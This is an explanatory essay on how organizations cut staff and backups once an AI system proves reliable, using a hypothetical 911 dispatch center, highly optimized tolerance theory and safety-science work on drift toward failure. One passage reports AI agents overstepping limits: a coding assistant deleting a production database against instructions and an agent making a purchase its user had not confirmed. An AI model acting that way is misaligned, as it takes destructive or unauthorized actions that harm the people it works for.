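# Efficiency optimization around AI reliability and the fragility it creates

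## What it means to build a system around a reliable AI

When an AI system almost never fails, the people who depend on it start to arrange their work around its reliability. They let spare staff go, hold less stock, run vehicles closer together, stop practicing the manual version of the job and retire the separate backup. Each cut saves resources on ordinary days but removes something that would have limited the damage when the AI does fail. This rearrangement is called efficiency optimization around AI reliability, and the worry is that it swaps frequent small losses for rare large ones. The worry is older than AI. The theory of highly optimized tolerance holds that systems tuned for yield resist the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to rare ones.

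Suppose a county emergency center keeps twenty people on a shift to answer calls and send ambulances. The county brings in an AI dispatcher, and for a year the twenty work alongside it and find almost nothing to correct. The county then cuts the shift to four, closes the standby room across town, and sells several spare ambulances because the software positions the fleet so well. Nothing goes wrong for a long time, until one evening the software stops. Before the cuts, twenty practiced people would have taken over the phones with a delay of a minute or two. Now four people have to do the work of twenty, and some of them have not sent out an ambulance by hand in months.

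The center with four people is a thought experiment, though a budget office could propose every part of it. The American centers whose use of AI has made the news use it far more modestly. In New Orleans, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*, the software can take a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that Lake County, Indiana, which is badly short of staff, put an AI call-taker on its non-emergency line, where it handled more than 35,000 calls within months. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, and that the 740 professionals who responded broadly agreed it will never replace human workers.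 Some dispatchers have less confidence in their employers, and Moss (2026), in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, covered a union's lawsuit to keep AI off certain non-emergency calls in Onondaga County, New York.

### What surrounds the AI

The harm from each AI failure, whether in delay, money or lives, depends heavily on the staff and backups in place at the time. In the imagined county, the software lowered the failure rate, while the staffing decision increased the harm per failure. These were separate changes, but they tend to happen together because the good year is used to justify the cuts. A budget that treats them as one project can easily show only the improvement.

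The county cut its margin, meaning capacity, time, distance, stock or skill beyond what ordinary operation needs. This margin included the sixteen call-takers, the spare ambulances and the habit of dispatching by hand. Margin looks like waste on nearly every day. Goldstein (2026), a former chief information officer of Chicago, wrote in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the return on stability spending is "the bad day that doesn't happen", which no dashboard will display.

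Some margin serves as a fallback, meaning the people, equipment or procedure that take over when the AI fails. Oakland's police dispatch center needed a fallback in October 2026, when its dispatch software froze, its phone lines and internet failed, and it had to reroute calls, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in regulated firms, Shelby (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby's example is a bank that puts a chatbot on its customer line and keeps a staffed contact center behind it. The service can survive losing the chatbot as long as the contact center can absorb the load. If the bank shrinks the contact center below that size, its register may still list a fallback, but the contact center could not handle the calls. People can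 also lose the skills they need to take over. *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives, in a simple model of skill loss, that people must work a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent as AI failures become rarer.

A fallback usually has to be switched on, whereas a passive defense limits harm without any person or system having to detect the failure, decide or act. For example, if half of the county's phone lines bypassed the AI and ran straight to human desks, an AI failure could affect only half the callers, even if nobody noticed it.

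In April 2014, a coding error stopped a call-routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, from passing emergency calls to 81 call centers in seven states for six hours, according to *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), the investigation by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The operator, Intrado, had a second hub in Miami that could have taken the traffic at once, but switching to it depended on detecting the failure. The failed device sent 4,500 alarms, the monitoring system grouped them into a summary, and the staff did not see how serious the problem was. When they moved the traffic to Miami, service came back almost immediately.

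Two more terms, safe state and tight coupling, describe how much time people have to respond to a failure. A safe state is a condition a system can enter when it fails and remain in without causing harm. An aircraft in flight has to reach one, such as being parked at a gate. An emergency center has no safe state, because people go on having heart attacks while it is down. Tight coupling means that there is no time or buffer between steps, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. If an ambulance leaves the second the AI picks an address, it will already be on the road when someone notices that the address is wrong. Allowing thirty seconds for a human check would loosen the coupling, but it would also delay help for every cardiac arrest in the county.

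### Probability times harm

Engineers commonly compare arrangements like these by expected loss, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …, where each p is the probability of a failure and each x is the harm that failure does. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives this quantity for a single scenario as probability times damage.

This example considers one kind of failure, with its probability given per day and its harm in arbitrary units. The "Before" row is the old, less reliable system, fully staffed. The other two rows show the reliable AI with different levels of cuts.

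| Arrangement | Chance of failure per day | Harm per failure | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After, moderate cuts | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |
| After, deep cuts | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Failures are now a hundred times rarer, so expected loss rises only if each failure does more than a hundred times as much harm as before. With the moderate cuts, a failure does fifty times as much harm, so expected loss halves. The deep cuts exceed the hundredfold limit, and the county now loses ten times as much on average as it did with the old, less reliable system.

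These are two different complaints, and arguments about AI and fragility often confuse them. The complaint against the deep cuts is that the county made a bad trade by its own accounting, and anyone who accepts the numbers should agree. That complaint is false for the moderate cuts, so a critic has to explain why a smaller average loss is still not good enough. One possible answer is that a county might recover from a hundred one-unit days but never from one fifty-unit day. Another is that one failure in 10,000 days is one in about 27 years, so a single county may never have enough failures for the average to mean much, whereas an insurer covering hundreds of counties would. But these answers depend on what people owe each other and how much ruin they will risk, and the critic has to argue for those judgments.

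Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought it misleading to reduce risk to a single number, "probability times consequence", because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and drew it as a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. In the example, the moderate cuts lower the chance of losing at least 1 unit on a given day from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but raise the chance of losing 50 from zero to 1 in 10,000. The curves for before and after the cuts therefore cross, and an average would not show this. The far end of the curve, where outcomes are least likely and most harmful, is called the tail.

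*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this thinking to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It measures how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how severe the violation is, and multiplies the two to get a safety score. It leaves this score out of the agent's overall reliability grade because averaging would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes such harm in the remaining 1%.

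The two complaints overlap when the county underestimates how often its AI fails. Suppose it believes the AI fails once in 10,000 days, but the true rate is once in 1,000. The moderate cuts then carry an expected loss of 0.05, five times worse than before, and the apparent dispute about values was a mistake about the failure rate.

### Three ways for an AI to fail

An AI can fail in ways that have little in common. Sometimes the service is unavailable, as when dispatch software stops running. People find out quickly, and the harm depends on how well and for how long they can manage without the AI.

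The AI may instead be wrong in one case, such as sending one ambulance to the wrong Elm Street. Rabanser and colleagues list two well-known errors of this sort: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase its user had not confirmed. The harm is limited to the one case, though the person waiting for the ambulance could die. The margin lost here is a second person who might have caught the error.

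The AI may also be wrong everywhere in the same way. For example, an update could make the AI dispatcher rank a common stroke symptom as low priority. It would still answer every call on time and in the right format, but every patient with that symptom would wait. Shelby describes the same problem at a bank whose credit model slowly loses accuracy as the bank moves into a new group of customers. The monitors stay green throughout because they check only whether the service is up. When many firms rent the same model, the error can reach all of them at once. The harm grows with the number of cases handled before somebody notices, and a center that has let its human dispatchers go has lost the people most likely to notice that many stroke patients are being treated late.

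An uptime figure measures only outages, so an AI with 99.99% availability can still be wrong about strokes all year. No single remedy works for every failure, because a second copy of the same model would help with some outages but would repeat the errors about strokes.

### Disruption and catastrophe

Disruption means lost hours and money, while catastrophe means mass or irreversible harm. On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide after a flood of data made its radio and radar links unstable. Investigators suspect a newly installed router, and *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) doesn't mention AI. Airlines canceled more than 12,000 flights, but about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. This was an enormous disruption but not a catastrophe, partly because the planes on the ground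 were in a safe state and those in the air had backup radios and procedures for reaching one. The AI outages of 2026 need to be classified the same way, because a large financial loss doesn't show whether lives were at risk.

The 2014 emergency-call outage is harder to classify. More than 6,600 calls never reached a call center, and over 11 million people lost dependable access to 911 for up to six hours. Apparently nobody died. IEEE Spectrum attributed this to luck, because the hub failed late at night, in calm weather, when few people were calling. The same coding error during an evening windstorm could have been much worse. The harm per failure in the table above is therefore an average over favorable and unfavorable conditions, and a run of failures that caused only disruption is weak evidence that the next one will do the same.

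The definition of catastrophe above also fits emergency services poorly. Because a death is irreversible, one lost call can count as a catastrophe. The word then covers both one death and ten thousand, so it helps to give the number of deaths.

### What the cuts pay for

Keeping a margin of spare staff can lead to deaths too. The salary of a call-taker who sits idle in case of a failure that may come once in 27 years could pay a paramedic instead. An El Paso County official in Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025) called answer time the most critical metric in 911 work and wanted an AI to take non-emergency calls so that people could answer urgent ones sooner. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported in *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) that AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one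 center and by 36% on average at another. Many centers are already short of staff, and for them the AI creates margin.

Even the deep cuts can leave the county better off on average. They add 0.09 units a day to its expected loss from failures, so it comes out ahead if quicker answers and extra paramedics save more than that. The benefit comes every day, while the loss may be decades away. Kaplan and Garrick argued, in discussing nuclear reactors, that every alternative, including doing nothing, must go through the same risk analysis. The older system may even be the more fragile one. The FCC warned that consolidating call routing into a few sites saves money but can greatly multiply the impact of one failure. It also concluded that the newer networks, if properly built, would probably have reduced the effect of a severe 2012 storm on emergency calls.

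The harm an AI outage causes depends largely on how an organization uses the staff time the AI frees. In Dakota County, Minnesota, AI assistants answered 33% of the center's calls in one year, according to Firehouse's *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls*. If a center like that keeps all its call-takers, an outage returns them to the workload they had before the AI, and many of the returning calls can wait. If it cuts its call-takers by a third to match the reduced workload, the same outage leaves each remaining person with 50% more calls than they handled before the AI.

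## How optimization moves losses into rare events

A planner who makes no mistakes can still build a system whose worst failures are severe. A limited budget and the aim of keeping average losses low are enough to cause this, because money spent on a common failure usually prevents more harm than the same money spent on a rare one. *Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) gave this idea its name, usually shortened to HOT. Carlson and Doyle had living things and advanced engineering in mind, but they used a forest to explain the idea.

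### Sparks and firebreaks

The forest is a square grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on a random cell. If the cell holds a tree, the fire spreads to every tree it can reach through neighboring cells and then goes out. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. The forester knows from past fires how likely a spark is to land on each cell.

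Trees planted at random form separate clumps below a density of about 59%. Above that density, most of them join into one clump that spans the grid, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it, so each further tree lowers the expected yield. A forester who chooses the cells can plant far more densely by leaving thin lines of empty cells as firebreaks. The empty cells are margin, because they could have held trees, and a passive defense, because they stop a fire even if nobody has noticed it.

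Leaving a cell empty always gives up one tree, but it prevents more burning where sparks are common. The firebreaks therefore concentrate in spark-prone areas and divide them into small patches, while areas with few sparks keep a few large patches. As a result, frequent fires are small and the rare ones are large. In a short letter with the same main title, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle modeled this on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with sparks concentrated toward one corner. Their program added trees one at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The pattern doesn't depend on a highly skilled designer, because the program never planned more than one tree ahead.

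Fires in such a forest are on average much smaller than in a random forest of the same density, but the optimization also makes the forest sensitive to changes it was not designed for. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads into the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest changes almost nothing. If sparks land evenly on a forest laid out for clustered sparks, large fires become more common than small ones, because most of the ground belongs to large patches.

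Carlson and Doyle saw the same combination in computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they called such systems "robust yet fragile" and argued that the two properties occur together in highly organized systems and are not accidents of design.

### How large the patches should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a smoothed version of the forest exactly. They gave the whole forest an area of 1 and wrote p for the probability density of a spark at each point and s for the area of the patch around that point. In two dimensions the average yield is

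Y = 1 − ∫ p s dA − 2ag ∫ s^(−1/2) dA

The first integral is the average area burned. The second is the cost of the firebreaks, where a is the cost per unit of length and g is a number near 1 that depends on the shape of the patches. Small patches need more firebreak for each acre they enclose, so s has a negative power in that integral.

Enlarging the patch around a point increases the expected burning and reduces the firebreak cost. The yield is highest where these two effects cancel:

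s = (ag / p)^(2/3)

The forester therefore leaves patches a hundred times larger where sparks are a thousand times rarer. The expected burning per acre, p times s, is still ten times lower there, so leaving those patches large is right on average.

This layout produces a power law, a pattern in which multiplying the size of an event by some factor always divides its frequency by a fixed power of that factor. *The power of design* (Newman, 2000) notes that economists call this pattern fat tails and linguists call it Zipf's law. If the sparks follow a bell curve around one spot, each tenfold drop in p outward from that spot adds a ring of the same area. The chance that a spark lands beyond a given ring therefore falls in proportion to p, while the patches grow as p^(−2/3), so the chance of a fire of at least size s falls as s^(−3/2). Fires above a minimum size become a thousand times rarer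 when that minimum rises a hundredfold, but they are still far more common than a normal distribution would lead people to expect.

### Three kinds of AI failure

*Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) replaces the map with a list of possible events, which can also describe a system without patches or perimeters, such as a dispatch center. Each event has a probability and receives a share, r, of a limited resource. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/r^β, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best split, and β measures how quickly extra resource reduces the loss. The rule for compressing messages is a special case, in which common symbols get short codes and rare symbols get long ones. That arrangement is acceptable in compression because a long code is only a minor inconvenience.

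Suppose β is 1, so that loss is 1/r, and the county with the AI dispatcher has ten units of staff time for dealing with the AI's failures. When something goes wrong, the probability is 0.9 that the AI has mishandled a single call, 0.09 that it has gone down for a few minutes, and 0.01 that it is down or wrong about every call for a whole shift.

Spending more staff time on one kind of failure reduces its expected loss at the rate p/r², where p is its probability and r is its share of staff time. If this rate is higher for one kind than for another, the county can lower its total expected loss by moving staff time to the kind with the higher rate. The total is lowest when all the rates are equal, which happens when each share is proportional to the square root of the probability.

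| Kind of failure | Probability | Resource, best split | Loss, best split | Loss, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.9 | 7.03 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Brief outage | 0.09 | 2.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| AI fails everywhere | 0.01 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Expected loss | | | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The best split lowers the expected loss by 39% compared with an equal split, but it makes the worst event four and a half times as harmful. This happens without anyone being careless, and the widespread failure accounts for only about 7% of the expected loss.

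This result depends on the assumed 0.01 probability of widespread failure. If that failure is more likely than the county thinks, and single-call errors are less likely by the same amount, each additional 0.01 of probability adds about 0.012 to the optimized split's expected loss. The equal split's expected loss is 0.3 whatever the probabilities are, so it is lower once the true probability of widespread failure passes about 0.108, roughly 11 times the assumed value. That is a big error, but a county that has never seen the event has little to base an estimate on. Doyle and Carlson warned that misjudging small probabilities is especially dangerous because planners devote few resources to those events, and that the resulting loss can be about as large as the largest event.

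Suppose the AI makes a failure a hundred times rarer and margin costs the same as before. Under the square-root rule, a careful planner then keeps a tenth as much margin against that failure, and each failure does ten times as much harm. The harm per failure rises about 22-fold when β is 2, and approaches but never reaches a hundredfold as β grows. The county's deep cuts raised it a thousandfold for the same hundredfold improvement. In this model, no planner with accurate probabilities would cut that deeply unless staff time had also become far more valuable elsewhere. HOT can therefore explain why a sensible organization lets its rare failures get somewhat worse, but only a mistake or some other pressure would explain the deep cuts.

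### Giving up a little yield

Engineers often deal with this kind of fragility by aiming slightly below the optimum. A forester would plant somewhat fewer trees than the yield calculation recommends. Newman and colleagues gave a further reason to do this. They argued that maximizing yield is a poor goal even if the forester knows every probability and builds every firebreak perfectly, because it means accepting an occasional enormous fire. They compared it to a gambler who always bets for the highest average return and is certain to go broke eventually.

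They called their alternative COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations". The forester maximizes the average of (1 − s)^α / α, where 1 − s is the fraction of the forest that survives, instead of the average surviving area. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary HOT. With a lower α, each lost acre counts for more when little forest is left, and once α is negative, losing the whole forest counts as an infinite loss. Small fires then follow the same power law as before, but large ones become much rarer, and the chance of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest.

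In simulations on a 128-by-128 grid, the forest planted for yield alone had a mean yield of 0.904. The yield was 0.900 with α at −3 and 0.888 with α at −5, so even the strong aversion to large fires reduced the yield by less than 2%. Newman and colleagues cautioned that the reduction could be larger in other models, such as a smoothed forest with expensive firebreaks or the resource version used for the county above. They conjectured, but didn't test, that COLD forests would also be more robust to gaps in firebreaks and to changes in the sparks.

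Protection may look inexpensive here partly because the grid model counts only the land that firebreaks occupy. Manning, Carlson and Doyle pointed out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that a firebreak across a grid with N cells on each side takes up only 1/N of the land. On a very large grid, the forester could eliminate essentially all fires while giving up almost no land. Real firebreaks and backup dispatch rooms also cost money to build and maintain.

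We can also expect the first bit of caution to add little to the average loss for a more general reason that doesn't depend on the grid. At the best split the rates are equal, so moving a small amount of resource toward the worst failure barely changes the average loss but immediately reduces the worst loss. If the county moves 0.1 of its ten units from single calls to the widespread failure, its expected loss rises by about 0.1% and the harm from the widespread failure falls by 12%.

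Protecting further against the widespread failure raises the expected loss more. Suppose the county minimizes the average of the squared losses, which gives large losses extra weight. The widespread failure then does 0.76 units of harm, down from 1.35, and the expected loss rises by 5.6%, from 0.182 to 0.192. If the widespread failure is more than about 2.7 times as likely as the county assumed, this cautious split also has the lower expected loss. So a county that thinks its estimate could be off by a factor of three has a reason to choose this split even if it isn't averse to risk.

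The calculation assumes that margin can be added in small amounts. Half a backup dispatch room may be useless, in which case the county has to pay for the whole room before it gets any protection.

### A forest with many owners

In HOT, a single forester manages the whole forest. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, considered this a natural criticism of the theory, because power grids and the internet have many owners who each manage their own part. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots and varied the number of owners from 1 to 16,384. Each owner tried to maximize its own surviving trees minus the cost of planting them, ignoring any fire that spread to the neighbors. The owners adjusted their plots in repeated rounds until the layout roughly settled.

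With up to about a thousand selfish owners, the owners generally planted fewer trees than the single forester did, although one would expect them to plant too many. The single forester had packed the firebreaks around the spot where lightning was most likely and left the rest of the forest unprotected. Owners elsewhere couldn't count on their neighbors to stop a fire, so they gave up some land for firebreaks of their own, and neighbors sometimes built one together. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks spread more evenly over the map and their placement depended less on where lightning was likely.

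Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the center of the lightning to random places. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners withstood the change much better than the single forester's. Under the original lightning, forests with fewer than 256 owners also stayed close to the best possible total value across a wide range of settings. Some firebreaks that a central planner would have removed as waste were therefore useful when the hazard map was wrong.

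The case for splitting systems up is weaker than this suggests. Large fires grew steadily larger with the number of owners, even under the lightning the owners had prepared for. With 4,096 owners and free planting, the total value fell almost to zero, because a plot of four cells is usually too small to be worth a firebreak. Dividing the forest among many owners therefore made it less fragile to a changed hazard but gave it a heavier tail under the expected one.

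In the AI case, the owners would be hospitals, banks or counties that each keep their own fallback. The comparison no longer holds if they all rent the same model, because a fault in that model can affect all of them at once, whereas the simulation dropped only one spark at a time.

### Bode's integral

Control engineering, Doyle's own field, has a stricter trade-off of a related kind. A feedback controller measures an error and corrects it, as cruise control does when a car slows down on a hill. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω. When the size of S is below 1 the controller is damping the disturbance, and when it is above 1 the controller is making it worse. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, for a broad class of feedback loops,

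∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. Any damping in one range of frequencies requires amplification in another. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band one unit wide. That contributes about −2.3 to the integral, so the controller has to add 2.3 somewhere else. If it can spread this over a band ten units wide, it makes disturbances there only 26% larger. If it has a band just one unit wide, it makes them ten times larger.

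The result holds for linear systems whose properties don't change over time, provided that the loop is stable both with and without feedback and that its response falls off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². If the loop is unstable without feedback, as with a rocket that tips over when left alone, the right-hand side is positive and the controller has to amplify more than it damps. If the response falls off only as fast as 1/ω, the integral can be negative, which means the controller damps more than it amplifies. In practice, much of the harm comes from the limited range of frequencies to which real hardware can respond, because it prevents the designer from spreading the amplification thinly.

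HOT has no conservation law like this. In the county's example, the best split had a lower expected loss than the equal one, and an eleventh unit of staff time could reduce all three losses at once. In the linear feedback loops Bode studied, making a system more robust in one respect must make it equally fragile in another. An emergency center with an AI dispatcher is not such a loop, and its managers may be able to remove some fragility without adding any elsewhere.

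### Testing the theory

People often cite power laws in the sizes of fires and blackouts as evidence for HOT, but self-organized criticality is a well-known rival explanation. In its forest model, trees sprout at random in empty cells and lightning burns whole clumps. Without any planning, the forest reaches a state with clumps of every size, and the fires follow a power law too. Finding a power law in the data therefore doesn't show that anybody optimized anything. Carlson and Doyle themselves called the power law "the least consequential" of the four features of HOT.

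The exponent is more informative, and HOT has a mixed record in predicting it. The formula of Newman and colleagues gives −3/2 for the chance of a fire of at least a given size, but they acknowledged that real forest fires show about −1/2. If the minimum size is raised a hundredfold, fires of at least that size should be a thousand times rarer according to the formula, but in the data they are only about ten times rarer.

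The resource version does better. Doyle and Carlson set β to 2 because firebreaks are lines that divide an area. This gives an exponent of −1/2, which closely matched the sizes of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. The standard model of self-organized criticality gives about −0.15, which would make very large fires much too common. California brush fires fit a β of 1 instead, and Doyle and Carlson suggested that the rugged terrain there already breaks up the land.

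Manning and colleagues later worked out why two versions of the same theory disagree. The smoothed version assumes that firebreaks are so dense that patch size changes gradually from point to point. That assumption fails where firebreaks are few and patches are big, which is where large fires happen. In a one-dimensional model that covers both situations, they found an exponent of −2 for small events and −1 for large ones. They knew of no clear real example that fits the smoothed version, possibly because people mostly record large events.

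So −3/2 is evidence against the smoothed forest but not against HOT as a whole. The resource version's good fit is still less impressive than it looks, because the model yields the exponent in the data only if we assume that the records combine many separate systems. Doyle and Carlson conceded that nobody had deliberately optimized these forests as the model describes. They also noted that fires from before human intervention have similar exponents, and proposed that natural barriers may act as firebreaks. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, a study of wildfire suppression, likewise describes the optimizer as any process that favors high average growth over time. By that definition almost any old forest counts as optimized, which makes the theory hard to refute. Self-organized criticality is also still useful. According to *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice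 and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, its best-known forest-fire model is obviously oversimplified but reproduces some properties of real wildfires well.

A better test is to disturb the system. Carlson and Doyle suggested that if small rearrangements radically change a system's behavior, it probably has highly optimized tolerance (HOT). Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tried something similar in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, measuring how sensitive three computer models of cell division were to changes in their parts. The fragile mechanisms they identified included some that clinical cancer trials target. This supports the claim that evolved networks resist some disturbances and are very sensitive to others, but it doesn't show that optimization made them that way.

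### Using HOT to think about organizations

No published study seems to have fitted HOT to an organization that depends on AI, so its value here depends on how well its assumptions apply. The allocation argument applies best. It requires a limited budget, diminishing returns from spending on each kind of failure, and managers who judge the result by its average. Many budget offices work roughly like this. The managers don't need much foresight. The program that placed one tree at a time produced the familiar pattern of patches, and yearly budget cuts, each made where it seems to do the least harm, work in much the same way.

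The sensitivity to misjudged hazards also carries over, and it may be worse with AI. The forester plans for a fixed pattern of sparks, but an AI vendor changes where errors are likely whenever it releases a new version of its model, perhaps several times a year. A county may therefore have assigned its staff based on the mistakes of a version that is no longer in use.

The exponents are only an analogy, because they come from how the length of a boundary grows with the area inside it, and staffing has no such geometry. To estimate β for the county, someone would have to measure how quickly its losses fall with each extra person on the shift. Without that measurement, the 0.14 and 1.35 in the example show only the direction in which optimization pushes losses.

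HOT also doesn't specify how bad the worst loss is in absolute terms. The 1.35 units could represent a day of refunds or a hundred deaths. A company whose AI handles refunds can follow the square-root rule exactly and never face anything worse than disruption, but an emergency center that follows the same rule may be accepting the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Doyle and Carlson also assumed that events are independent and that moving resources doesn't change the events' probabilities. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI dispatcher. The people who check individual calls may also catch a bad update, so if the county lays them off, a widespread failure becomes more likely as well as more harmful. A planner who treats its probability as fixed will then underestimate the harm the layoffs cause.

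Adding safeguards can also make a system fragile, as cutting margin can. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argued that advanced systems are complex mainly because they include mechanisms for robustness, and that this complexity can create new weaknesses. The alarm summary that misled staff in the 2014 emergency-call outage was one such weakness. An organization that responds to HOT by adding monitors and automatic switches increases this risk. A firebreak has far fewer parts that can fail, although in the forest model a single stray tree can let the fire through.

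## Why organizations spend reliability gains on output

A planner who follows the square-root rule lets a rare failure get somewhat worse, but wouldn't cut a shift from twenty call-takers to four. Safety researchers argue that deeper cuts can happen without a plan or an arithmetic error, because people feel pressure to save money and effort every day but may go years without needing a particular margin.

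Suppose the county removes one call-taker from the shift in each yearly budget. Over sixteen years the shift shrinks from twenty people to four, though nobody ever votes on the full reduction. Each year the managers compare the service with the year before and see no difference. If the AI fails on one day in 10,000, the county has about a 56% chance of getting through the sixteen years without a failure.

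### Drift toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke past the first, the staff have more work than they will accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People constantly make small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push to avoid bankruptcy and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. An accident may follow if someone crosses it and can't go back.

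Backup protections can hide this movement. When a plant has several layers of defense, a worker who skips one sees no effect, because the others still hold. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers, which the worker usually doesn't know. Rasmussen therefore expected such defenses to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. The operations managers had also transferred it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and were pressing the crews to work faster. Each department was saving money within its own area, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen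 argued that if someone had prevented the error that sank the ship, another would probably have caused an accident later.

This explains Zeebrugge persuasively, but Rasmussen's main cases were all disasters, including Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak. An investigator who starts from a disaster can nearly always find earlier cost-cutting. It would count against the model if many companies under heavy cost pressure kept their safety margins for years without any rule or campaign to protect them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the proposed pressures are enough to cause the drift, but not that real organizations behave this way.

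*How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance*, a survey of 122 high-risk organizations, comes closer to a test. It reports that where work had become more intense, people complied less with safety rules and took less part in safety activities. But one safety engineer or manager rated both the workload and the safety behavior in each organization, so some of the correlation could come from respondents who tended to rate everything negatively.

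Rasmussen doubted that adding margin would solve the problem, because people would adapt to it and move back toward the boundary. A redesign could even reduce safety if it made the loss of control more sudden. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it. Safety campaigns can also push against cost pressure, but only while someone keeps them going.

### The law of stretched systems

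Rasmussen's pressures act even when the technology stays the same. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes a related "law of stretched systems," which holds that every system operates at its capacity and that people will use any improvement to work more intensely and at a faster tempo. Woods, a researcher on people and automation, took an example from a military history of the Gulf War. Designers meant much of the new equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used it to demand more work, done faster and in more complicated ways.

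The law predicts that once the county has an AI dispatcher, it will give the twenty call-takers other duties, take on more calls, or employ fewer call-takers, rather than let them have a quieter shift. Any of these three changes could be sensible, but each leaves fewer people free when the software stops.

The law covers "every system", so a single organization that kept its slack would refute it, although a defender could always reply that the slack will disappear eventually. In a 2025 interview summarized by Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, Woods claimed more modestly that leaders rarely use a new technology to lower the workload or create a buffer. A researcher could check this by following many adoptions for several years and counting how many organizations still had the extra capacity at the end. The understaffed emergency centers that gave their non-emergency calls to an AI would be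 counterexamples if their staff numbers did not fall.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

A call-taker who double-checks every address will answer fewer calls. The safety researcher Hollnagel (2013) calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organizations have limited time and effort to divide between preparing for an activity and carrying it out, so they can't maximize both. Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* argues that the adjustments people make to get through ordinary work also explain some of their failures, so studying failures alone is misleading. For example, a call-taker who routinely skips a confirmation question may save the next caller a minute a hundred times, but also once send an ambulance to the wrong street.

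*Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (2018) describes this trade-off in eight British general practices. The researchers watched staff handle prescription requests and conducted 62 interviews. Some practices relied on receptionists to process requests quickly, and others on doctors to use their clinical judgment. No practice maximized both speed and judgment. The practices thought the thorough approach was safer, but most of those that favored speed did so because they had many older or poorer patients and too much work.

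If working hours are fixed, the trade-off is almost a truism, because nobody can spend the same minute on two prescriptions. The more interesting claim is that better tools don't remove the trade-off, because demand grows until people have to choose again. A tool that kept work both faster and more careful after managers raised their targets would be evidence against that claim. Automated code review might be such a tool, and there are now some measurements of what happens when a company relies on it.

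### Coping with the unplanned

Some of the capacity that organizations cut was never assigned to a particular danger. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls this capacity graceful extensibility, the ability to keep working by stretching when a surprise exceeds what anyone planned for. It differs from robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances, and from the ability to rebound after a breakdown. A brittle system, by contrast, works normally up to its limit and then suddenly collapses.

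If the dispatch software stopped, twenty call-takers could skip the less important questions and spare one person to phone off-duty colleagues or ask the next county for help. Four call-takers who were already overloaded might know what to do but have nobody free to do it.

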